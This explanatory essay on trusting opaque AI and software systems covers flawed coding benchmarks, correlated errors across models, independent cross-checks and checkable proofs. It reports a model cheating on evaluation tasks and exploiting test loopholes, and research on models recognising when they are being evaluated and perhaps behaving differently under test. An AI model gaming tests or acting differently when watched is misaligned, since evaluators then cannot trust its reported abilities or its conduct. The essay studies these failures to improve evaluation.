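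OpenAI withdrew its support less than two years later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

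OpenAI picked problems that a model tended to fail, where tests that reject good answers would be most common, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. That figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. The audit did not examine the problems that models pass, where most tests that accept bad answers would be found.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. To solve one of them, it had to use a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not require, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the program's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Flawed tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, so the best published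 score of 80.9 per cent could have understated or overstated programming ability.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that set too and found flaws serious enough to distort results in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Even a correct answer key may not settle how to score an output. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that a model completes half the time.

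The model often broke the rules or exploited loopholes in the tests. METR (2026) detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
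| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting an attempt that used a short cut as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed much of the data on long tasks, which were the most informative, and R&D World reports that the resulting 95 per cent range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

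For someone deciding whether to use the model, the cheating may be more useful to know about than any of the time horizons. A customer who asks for working software wants to know how often the model will deliver something that only appears to work, and METR's usual rule comes closest to measuring that.

### A program that changes

The bound also assumes that the hospital uses the same program it tested. Shen treats a model as a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input anywhere and at any time. This is true of a single version of the X-ray network, but vendors replace versions, often because distribution shift has made the old one worse.

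*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis is not necessarily better, since retraining on additional data sometimes reduces accuracy. A doctor who works at two hospitals could get different diagnoses on the same day if each hospital retrains its copy of the system on its own patients. Updates also undermine what users have learned about when to rely on a system. The article cites experiments in which teams of people and programs did markedly worse just after an update, and recovered only as the people learned how the new version behaved.

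Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be, so only a long period without failures after the repair can restore confidence. By this standard, a hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month and receives a monthly update would never collect the 2,995 cases it needs for one version.

The hospital can check an update without starting over by running the old and new versions on the same old images. If the two versions disagree on 12 of 3,000 images, the number of errors across all 3,000 cannot have changed by more than 12, and the radiologists need to re-examine only those 12 to find out how the total changed. This comparison works even if nobody understands the update. But it loses its value if the vendor obtains the images and adjusts each new version until it does well on them.

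### Programs that behave differently under test

A system that behaves differently when people are testing it can pass any number of tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used signals such as speed and steering to detect a laboratory emissions test. The software switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed these emissions, and would have made the regulators more confident in a false figure.

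Someone at Volkswagen had to write the software that detected emissions tests, but testers worry that training could produce something similar in a language model without anyone intending it. A model trained on a lot of text about AI tests may be able to tell when it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

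A test result can be accurate even when the model recognises the test, just as a student who knows she is sitting an examination may write as she would at home. In the same year, Anthropic studied whether this recognition affected the behaviour of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the suspicion of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of their tests. Suppressing that activity may also have disturbed other things in the model, so the experiment suggests but does not prove that the suspicion affected its behaviour.

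The most direct remedy is to make the test part of ordinary work. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons into the bags on their screens. A hospital could mix old X-rays, whose diagnoses are known, into the day's images and send them through the same equipment. This is harder for a model that operates other people's computers, because the cases that matter most are those in which it could do serious harm, and testers cannot make those real.

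### Severe tests

The severity requirement, a general principle from the American philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, explains why these failures matter. Under this requirement, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. If a program would have passed a test even if the claim were false, passing provides no evidence for the claim, however well the program did.

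When a program makes no errors in a test, the probability that Mayo asks about is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the chance that a program that narrowly missed each standard would have made at least one error.

| Claimed error rate | After 300 images | After 2,995 images |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |

If a program makes no errors on 300 sampled images, that is strong evidence that it errs on fewer than 1 image in 100, but very weak evidence that it errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000.

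Severity also depends on how people arrived at the result. Suppose a vendor builds 100 versions of a program, each of which errs on 1 per cent of images, tests them all on 300 images, and advertises one that made no errors. Each version has only a 5 per cent chance of making no errors, but if the versions err independently, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will make none. The advertised version's score looks the same as that of a single program tested once. The hospital has to ask how many versions the vendor tested, or test the program again on images that the vendor has never seen.

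Leaked answers weaken a test in the same way, because a model that has memorised the solutions would pass whether or not it could program. Similarly, a car that detects laboratory conditions would pass however it performed on the road. Nobody can calculate the severity of such a test from the number of cases, because it depends on how likely the leak or detection was, which a tester may be unable to estimate well.

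Bayesian critics of Mayo object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was to begin with. Suppose that, of 1,000 programs on the market, 900 err on 1 image in 1,000 and 100 are perfect. All 100 perfect programs will classify 2,995 images without error, and so will about 45 of the others. Nearly a third of the programs that pass will fall short of the standard, although the test was severe. Mayo replies that severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Both matter to the hospital, but it often has no reliable information about how many programs are good, which is a practical reason to insist on severe tests.

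### How much evidence is enough

Figures such as 95 per cent confidence or an error rate of 1 in 1,000 are human choices, not mathematical requirements. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug is free of a deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

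Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept any hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and let other people decide what to do. A hospital and its vendor can partly divide the work this way. The vendor can publish the number of errors and images and leave the threshold to the doctors. But the vendor has already made choices that depend on what it considers a serious mistake, such as whether to count a doubtful shadow as pneumonia in the answer key. A bare error count also gives a missed early pneumonia the same weight as one of Humphreys' rare but egregious errors.

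Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies Rudner's argument to neural networks. She compares a network that distinguishes skin cancer from harmless moles with one that is meant to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both networks are opaque, and their developers used roughly the same method. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, though the network works only on white skin. The connection between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the second network needs much more outside evidence before anyone accepts what it seems to show. This could include better labels, stricter statistical thresholds, or independent research on the supposed connection.

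Some stricter thresholds require far more images than others. For an error-rate threshold of 1 in 1,000, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of error-free images required from 2,995 to 6,905. Keeping the confidence at 95 per cent and lowering the threshold to 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. Neither change helps much if the hospital thinks there is a one in ten chance that the answer key is unsound or that the sample does not resemble its patients, because more images of the same kind do not reduce that doubt. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about simulated testing in 2011. Once computers can run enormous numbers of cases, the main doubts concern the testing equipment and the source of the right answers. When the stakes are high, the hospital should probably spend its next month checking the labels instead of collecting more images.

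Refusing a good program can harm patients, so high stakes are not always a reason to wait. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If a hospital's radiologists miss 15 per cent of pneumonias, and a trial has shown that with the program's help they miss 10 per cent and raise no more false alarms, patients gain little from a rule that bars the program until someone shows that it errs on fewer than 1 image in 1,000.

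## Checking against independent methods

Testing a program requires known correct answers to compare with its output. Scientists with a new kind of instrument often have none, because nobody has observed what it shows in any other way. Scientists still came to trust microscopes and radio telescopes, in some cases before anyone understood how they worked. They relied heavily on checking results with a second, independent method, meaning one whose errors do not depend on the errors of the first.

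### The same dots under two microscopes

In *Microscopes* (1983), Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher of science, complains that philosophers treat microscopes as black boxes with a light at one end and a hole to peer through at the other. Early microscopes deserved some suspicion. Around 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow one in his laboratory, and in the 1860s people were still arguing about whether globules produced by the lenses were really in the living tissue. The German physicist Ernst Abbe did not explain how a microscope forms an image until 1873. By then people had long been right to believe much of what they saw, although their theory of how they saw it was wrong.

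Hacking thinks biologists' confidence in their microscopes came partly from manipulating the specimen. They could inject fluid into a cell and watch the needle enter and the fluid ooze out. Their confidence also came from agreement between different instruments. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and biologists wondered whether the microscope itself was producing them. They fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that a stained specimen gives off. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures. Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes kept producing identical false patterns. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots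 were not real, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

The grid supports a second argument. Its makers draw it large, with pen and ink, and shrink it photographically, so they know what a microscope should show. A dozen kinds of microscope all show the same letters. Hacking does not claim that such agreement is conclusive. Drivers are occasionally wrong when they see dark patches on a hot road, always in the same place from several angles, and reasonably conclude that they are puddles.

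According to Hacking, a biologist can use a microscope without knowing any optics. But his argument requires somebody to know that the two processes have little in common, as physicists know about electron beams and fluorescence. It is much harder to know this about two neural networks that read X-rays, because nobody can state how either recognises pneumonia. Agreement between two sources is informative only to the extent that their errors are independent, so this difficulty matters more than whether Duede is right that a network is not an instrument like a thermometer.

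### Franklin's strategies

Scientists can't always find a second instrument. The American physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin collected other strategies they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes these alongside Hacking's. The table lists some of them, each with an equivalent for the X-ray program.

| Strategy | Example from science | What a hospital could try |
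|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on known cases | A new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen | Run the program on old X-rays with known diagnoses |
| Intervene | A stained cell should change colour under the microscope | Erase the cloudy patch from an image and see whether the score falls |
| Eliminate sources of error | Before reporting electric discharges in Saturn's rings, scientists ruled out faulty data transmission, lightning and dust | Compare scores for patients who had X-rays on both a fixed and a portable machine |
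| Look for a pattern that a fault would not produce | Galileo's telescope might have created stray spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that moved like moons | See whether a patient's scores rise and fall with the illness |

None of these strategies guarantees a correct result, and Franklin expects scientists to use as many as they conveniently can. The last row shows why. If the network responds to the portable machine, a patient's score will rise when she becomes too ill to leave her bed and fall when she is well enough to walk to the fixed scanner. The scores will follow the illness closely, and only the comparison between machines will show the fault.

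Another of Franklin's strategies is to rely on a well-supported theory of the instrument, which is how people justify trusting radio telescopes. This isn't possible for the network, because nobody has such a theory of what it learned.

### The experimenter's regress

The British sociologist Harry Collins doubted that strategies like these settle serious disputes. Scientists count a result as correct if a good instrument produced it, but they recognise a good instrument by its correct results. If they don't already know the right answer, this reasoning seems circular. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. He thought scientists escape it by negotiation, in which careers and social interests play a part.

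Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. The American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by sending in pulses of known energy and checking that the detectors registered them. Collins replied that calibrating with a stand-in signal gives no independent reason to trust a detector, because it assumes that a real wave would affect the detector as the pulse does, and nobody had yet observed a real wave.

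Franklin answers that physicists had good reasons to side with the critics. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They had also analysed their data with Weber's own method and still found no waves. His method failed to detect the calibration pulses. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors, and he had reported matches between readings that turned out to be four hours apart. There is no formal rule for how many such problems are too many, but rejecting Weber's result was a reasoned judgement.

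Franklin also considers the case unusual, because in most experiments the stand-in signal is clearly adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quote Collins's own concession about a type of laser that was hard to build. Nobody argued about whether a finished one worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

The regress is therefore most troubling where there is no agreed sign of success. The hospital usually finds out later what was wrong with a patient, so it can escape the regress. If a program were supposed to measure something no doctor could ever confirm, its users would be in the same position as Weber's colleagues.

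### Imaging a black hole

Astronomers who image black holes are close to that position, since nobody can travel to one and look. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask whether these astronomers could still rely on opaque machine learning. Their case study is the Event Horizon Telescope, a collaboration that links radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of one telescope as wide as the Earth. In 2019 it published the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87, and in 2022 an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

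Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves. There are few telescopes, so most components are missing, and the measurements are noisy. The problem is *ill-posed*, because many very different images fit the data. Similarly, knowing only that two numbers add up to 10 isn't enough to determine them. Assuming that they are as close together as possible gives 5 and 5, but that answer depends as much on the assumption as on the sum. Imaging programs assume that the image is smooth, that the source is compact and that brightness is never negative. A ring in the picture might come from such assumptions rather than from the sky.

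The collaboration therefore used several imaging methods, each with many different settings. For Sagittarius A*, it sorted the resulting images into four groups by shape, three of which showed a ring. Overall, the results strongly favoured a ring. The positions of the bright spots on the ring varied with the method, so the astronomers did not trust them. The agreement between methods is good evidence that the ring is not an artefact of any one method. But all the methods used the same telescope data, so their agreement would not reveal a fault in the data.

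Machine learning is attractive because this work is slow. The collaboration published an image from its 2018 data in 2024 and one from its 2021 data in 2025. It observes for about a week a year, and a planned expansion would raise that to three months and later to the whole year. It had not used machine learning in its official imaging papers when Doboszewski and Elder wrote, but they discuss three candidates:

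- R2D2 builds an image in stages. At each stage a separate neural network improves the image, using what the previous stage failed to explain in the data. Its developers made it for another radio telescope, the Very Large Array.
- α-DPI estimates features such as the diameter of the ring. A neural network proposes values, and a second step checks how well they fit the telescope data.
- PRIMO fills the gaps in the data with patterns learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes. It has produced an image of M87's black hole that is sharper by a factor of two. It does not use a deep neural network.

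They propose four conditions for relying on such methods:

- *Training data.* The data should be large and diverse enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- *Bias tracking.* Researchers should keep track of any bias that their choices in building the algorithm may introduce.
- *Benchmarking.* Researchers should first test the algorithm in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
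- *Robustness.* The algorithm's results should converge with those of independent methods or lines of evidence.

An algorithm that meets the first three can be trusted for familiar work, such as monitoring the same two black holes at the same resolution, even if it is completely opaque. To be trusted in a new domain, such as images at higher resolution, it must also meet the fourth.

An example from cosmology shows what can go wrong with training data. Researchers trained a program on simulated galaxies, and it could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe to within 10 per cent. But a program trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another. The failure was hard to explain because nobody knew what the program had learned.

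PRIMO has a related problem. Its simulations model hot gas around a black hole, and for Sagittarius A* no single simulation matches all eleven facts astronomers have derived from observations. Six simulations seemed to, but each failed at least one check when researchers ran it for longer. The astronomers cannot tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is inaccurate. Doboszewski and Elder find this kind of opacity more worrying than any in a neural network, and a program trained on these simulations inherits it.

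For M87 the simulations do better, and PRIMO has passed some reassuring tests. It can recover images even when researchers train it on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, though it then needs more patterns. But its simulations assume a black hole mass that comes partly from the 2019 image, and it analyses the same 2017 data, so any agreement between its picture and the earlier one is partly due to these shared inputs. Doboszewski and Elder also reject conclusions based on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no other method can check them. They think R2D2 and α-DPI would be easier to compare with other methods, since conventional methods already do the same jobs.

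They conclude that astronomers should trust machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks, and that where such checks exist, there is little need to make the algorithm explainable. They add that if opaque methods can earn trust in a field this difficult, such methods can plausibly do so in many easier ones.

Their example of a successful check comes from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in its images. Researchers trained a classifier on these, and it suggested 2,487 new trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701 (about 68 per cent). Accepting every suggestion would have produced a much less reliable list, so the confirmed list owes its reliability to the experts as much as to the classifier. Checking a suggested trail takes less work than searching an archive, and people use proof checkers in mathematics for a similar reason.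 But the experts examined only what the classifier had flagged, so their check gives no information about the trails it missed.

Doboszewski and Elder suggest that once researchers have shown that a faster method agrees with independent ones, it may be enough to keep the option of checking particular results. This preserves the time saved by the faster method, but it relies on new data resembling the old. A hospital that stopped checking and later changed scanners would be relying on agreement shown with the old scanner. Doboszewski and Elder also note that bias in astronomy rarely harms anyone, whereas a defendant or a patient may have other reasons to want an explanation.

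### The cost of shared errors

The value of a second method depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

Suppose two programs each misread 5 per cent of X-rays. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 per cent, twelve times as many. The table shows the results for 10,000 images when each program can output only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

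| | Independent errors | 60 per cent overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| Programs disagree | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |

If the two programs' errors are independent, a shared verdict is wrong about once in 360 cases. With the overlap, it is wrong once in 32, not much better than the one in 20 for a single program. The programs would agree on 96 per cent of images with the overlap but only 90.5 per cent without it, so the hospital might well feel more confident in the overlapping pair, even though that pair's shared verdicts are less reliable.

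Programs can share errors without sharing any code, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose each program misreads 1 per cent of easy images and 41 per cent of hard ones, and one image in ten is hard. Each program's overall error rate is then 5 per cent. Even if the programs err independently within each group, both will be wrong on about 1.7 per cent of all images, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected if their errors were fully independent.

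### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. The promised gains of this method, called N-version programming, depend on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that others had already tested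 extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those tests, though the two would probably never have failed together if their failures had been independent.

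Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other people's.

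Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that several versions used together may be less reliable than independence predicts, but not that engineers should never use them. They counted two programs as failing together if both got anything wrong in the same test, even if they made different mistakes. The experiment provoked a dispute, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of the method of misdescribing their work.

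Measuring the overlap is especially hard for very reliable software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at the strictest reliability levels. The tests would take impossibly long, which is the problem the extra versions were supposed to solve.

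### Language models that make the same mistakes

N-version programming was rare because it was expensive, but language models have made programs cheap to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Others put the same question to several models and take the majority answer. In both cases the benefit depends on whether the models fail independently.

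*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. That pair was extreme, but models in general often shared wrong answers, and more accurate models did so more. The models tested are now old, but the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

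Agreement when both are wrong is not the 60 per cent in the X-ray example, which was the chance that the second program is wrong at all when the first is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in a single measure:

correlated wrong-answer agreement = cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

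For the X-ray programs, the figure would be 25 / 975 (2.6 per cent) with independent errors and 300 / 700 (43 per cent) with the overlap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect in a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy, but that alone would not explain the result. If 15 models were each right only 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

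At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which the study interprets as the models collectively "knowing" the answer. This interpretation is generous, because if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is small, and one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant. The study suggests that the models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar data, or that some questions are flawed.

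### Choosing a second method

A hospital could buy a second network to check its X-ray program, but the two may have learned from the same public images, and both would analyze the same X-ray. If the patient's heart hides the pneumonia, both are likely to miss it, and so is a human reader. Like Hacking's two microscopes, an X-ray and a blood test rely on different evidence and fail for different reasons, so the blood test may be the better check even if it is less accurate than the second network.

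The hospital can also measure the overlap. If the first program made 40 errors on 1,000 test images, doctors can run the second on those 40. If it gets 24 of them wrong, the estimated overlap is 60 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 45 to 75 per cent. The hospital can only do this if it knows the patients' final diagnoses. Astronomers have no such answers to check against for black holes, so they have to use what they know about how each method works to judge whether two methods are independent.

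## Checking each output instead of the system

Testing a program and comparing it with a second method both give evidence about how often it goes wrong. For some questions, a user can check the answer itself instead. If a program claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the claim is true, although finding those factors takes some searching. The check works no matter who wrote the program, how often it is right, or whether it behaves differently under test. Checking answers this way is useful wherever an answer is easier to check than to find.

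### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check matrix multiplication, a task computers perform constantly, including inside neural networks. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, a computer multiplies a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adds up the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000.

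Suppose a black box claims that C is the product of A and B. Freivalds' test has four steps:

1. Choose a random vector r, a list of n digits that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, reject C. If they agree, repeat with a new r.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only n² multiplications, so a round takes about 3n², or three million when n is 1,000.

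For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the box returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
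| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

Each round has at most a one-half chance of missing an error, whatever the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is d × rⱼ plus terms that do not depend on rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this number by d, so at least one of the two equally likely values makes it nonzero and exposes the error. The chance that twenty independent rounds all miss the error is at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

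When a hospital tests a program on sampled X-rays, the limit it puts on the error rate applies only to similar images. Freivalds' figure depends only on the checker's own random choices, so it holds for every pair of matrices and every black box, including one designed to deceive. The designer must not know r in advance, or he could construct a wrong C that passes. The arithmetic must also be exact. If the computer rounds its numbers, the checker has to tolerate small differences, and small errors will get through. As with the hospital's 95 per cent confidence, one in a million is the chance that a wrong product passes, not the chance that a product which passed is wrong.

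### Checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea in 1989 under the name *program checking*. Their checker receives an input and the black box's answer, and may run the box on other inputs. It should accept the answer if the box is right on every input, and very probably reject it if the answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to do less work of its own than solving the problem would take, so that it could not be another copy of the program with the same mistakes.

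With the further questions, a checker can verify some answers that come with no evidence. Suppose the box claims that two wiring diagrams differ by more than the names of their parts. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names, and asks whether the result matches the first diagram. If the claim is true, a correct box will answer yes whenever the checker picked the first diagram and no whenever it picked the second. If the claim is false, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the box has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. Twenty repetitions again reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

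Sometimes the program can supply a *certificate*, extra information that makes its answer easy to check. Suppose a host wants to seat her guests at two tables so that no enemies sit together. If the program finds a seating, she can check it against a list of which guests are enemies. If it reports that no seating exists, it can supply a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol are all enemies of one another, two of them must share a table. Such a ring exists whenever a seating doesn't, so the host can check either answer without trusting the program.

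In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues applied this to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They trained a small neural network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer to a checker. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18 and the proof can be the pair 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

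Because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. A network may fail to produce a valid proof, and will probably fail more often on numbers unlike those in its training. But an invalid proof is rejected, so the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one. Distribution shift therefore makes such a model less useful, but it doesn't make the accepted answers less trustworthy.

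### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued about machine-made proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of them could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours.

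The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. They believed it because a computer had run and returned a positive result, which Tymoczko considered a kind of experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon gives proofs at first but later only announces results, and his followers begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

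Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is one, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. In his view, computers changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that a long calculation by hand also depends on the empirical belief that the person doing it is good at arithmetic.

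Teller's distinction seems right, but it doesn't resolve Tymoczko's practical worry, because readers still need a reason to think the machine's part is a proof. In 1976 they had to trust programs Appel and Haken had written for this one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. Readers then had to trust only the checker, which they could also test on thousands of other proofs.

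### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A proof in Lean is a program. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one writes a program that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. A comparatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the program returns what the theorem requires. If the program returned the pair unswapped, it would supply a proof of P where a proof of Q was required, and the kernel would reject it.

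Proofs of hard theorems are enormous, but Lean's kernel checks them by applying the same few rules many times. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" or can add an unproved assumption, so readers also ask Lean to list every assumption a theorem depends on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

This separation between finding and checking became important in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent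 of the main results have Lean proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

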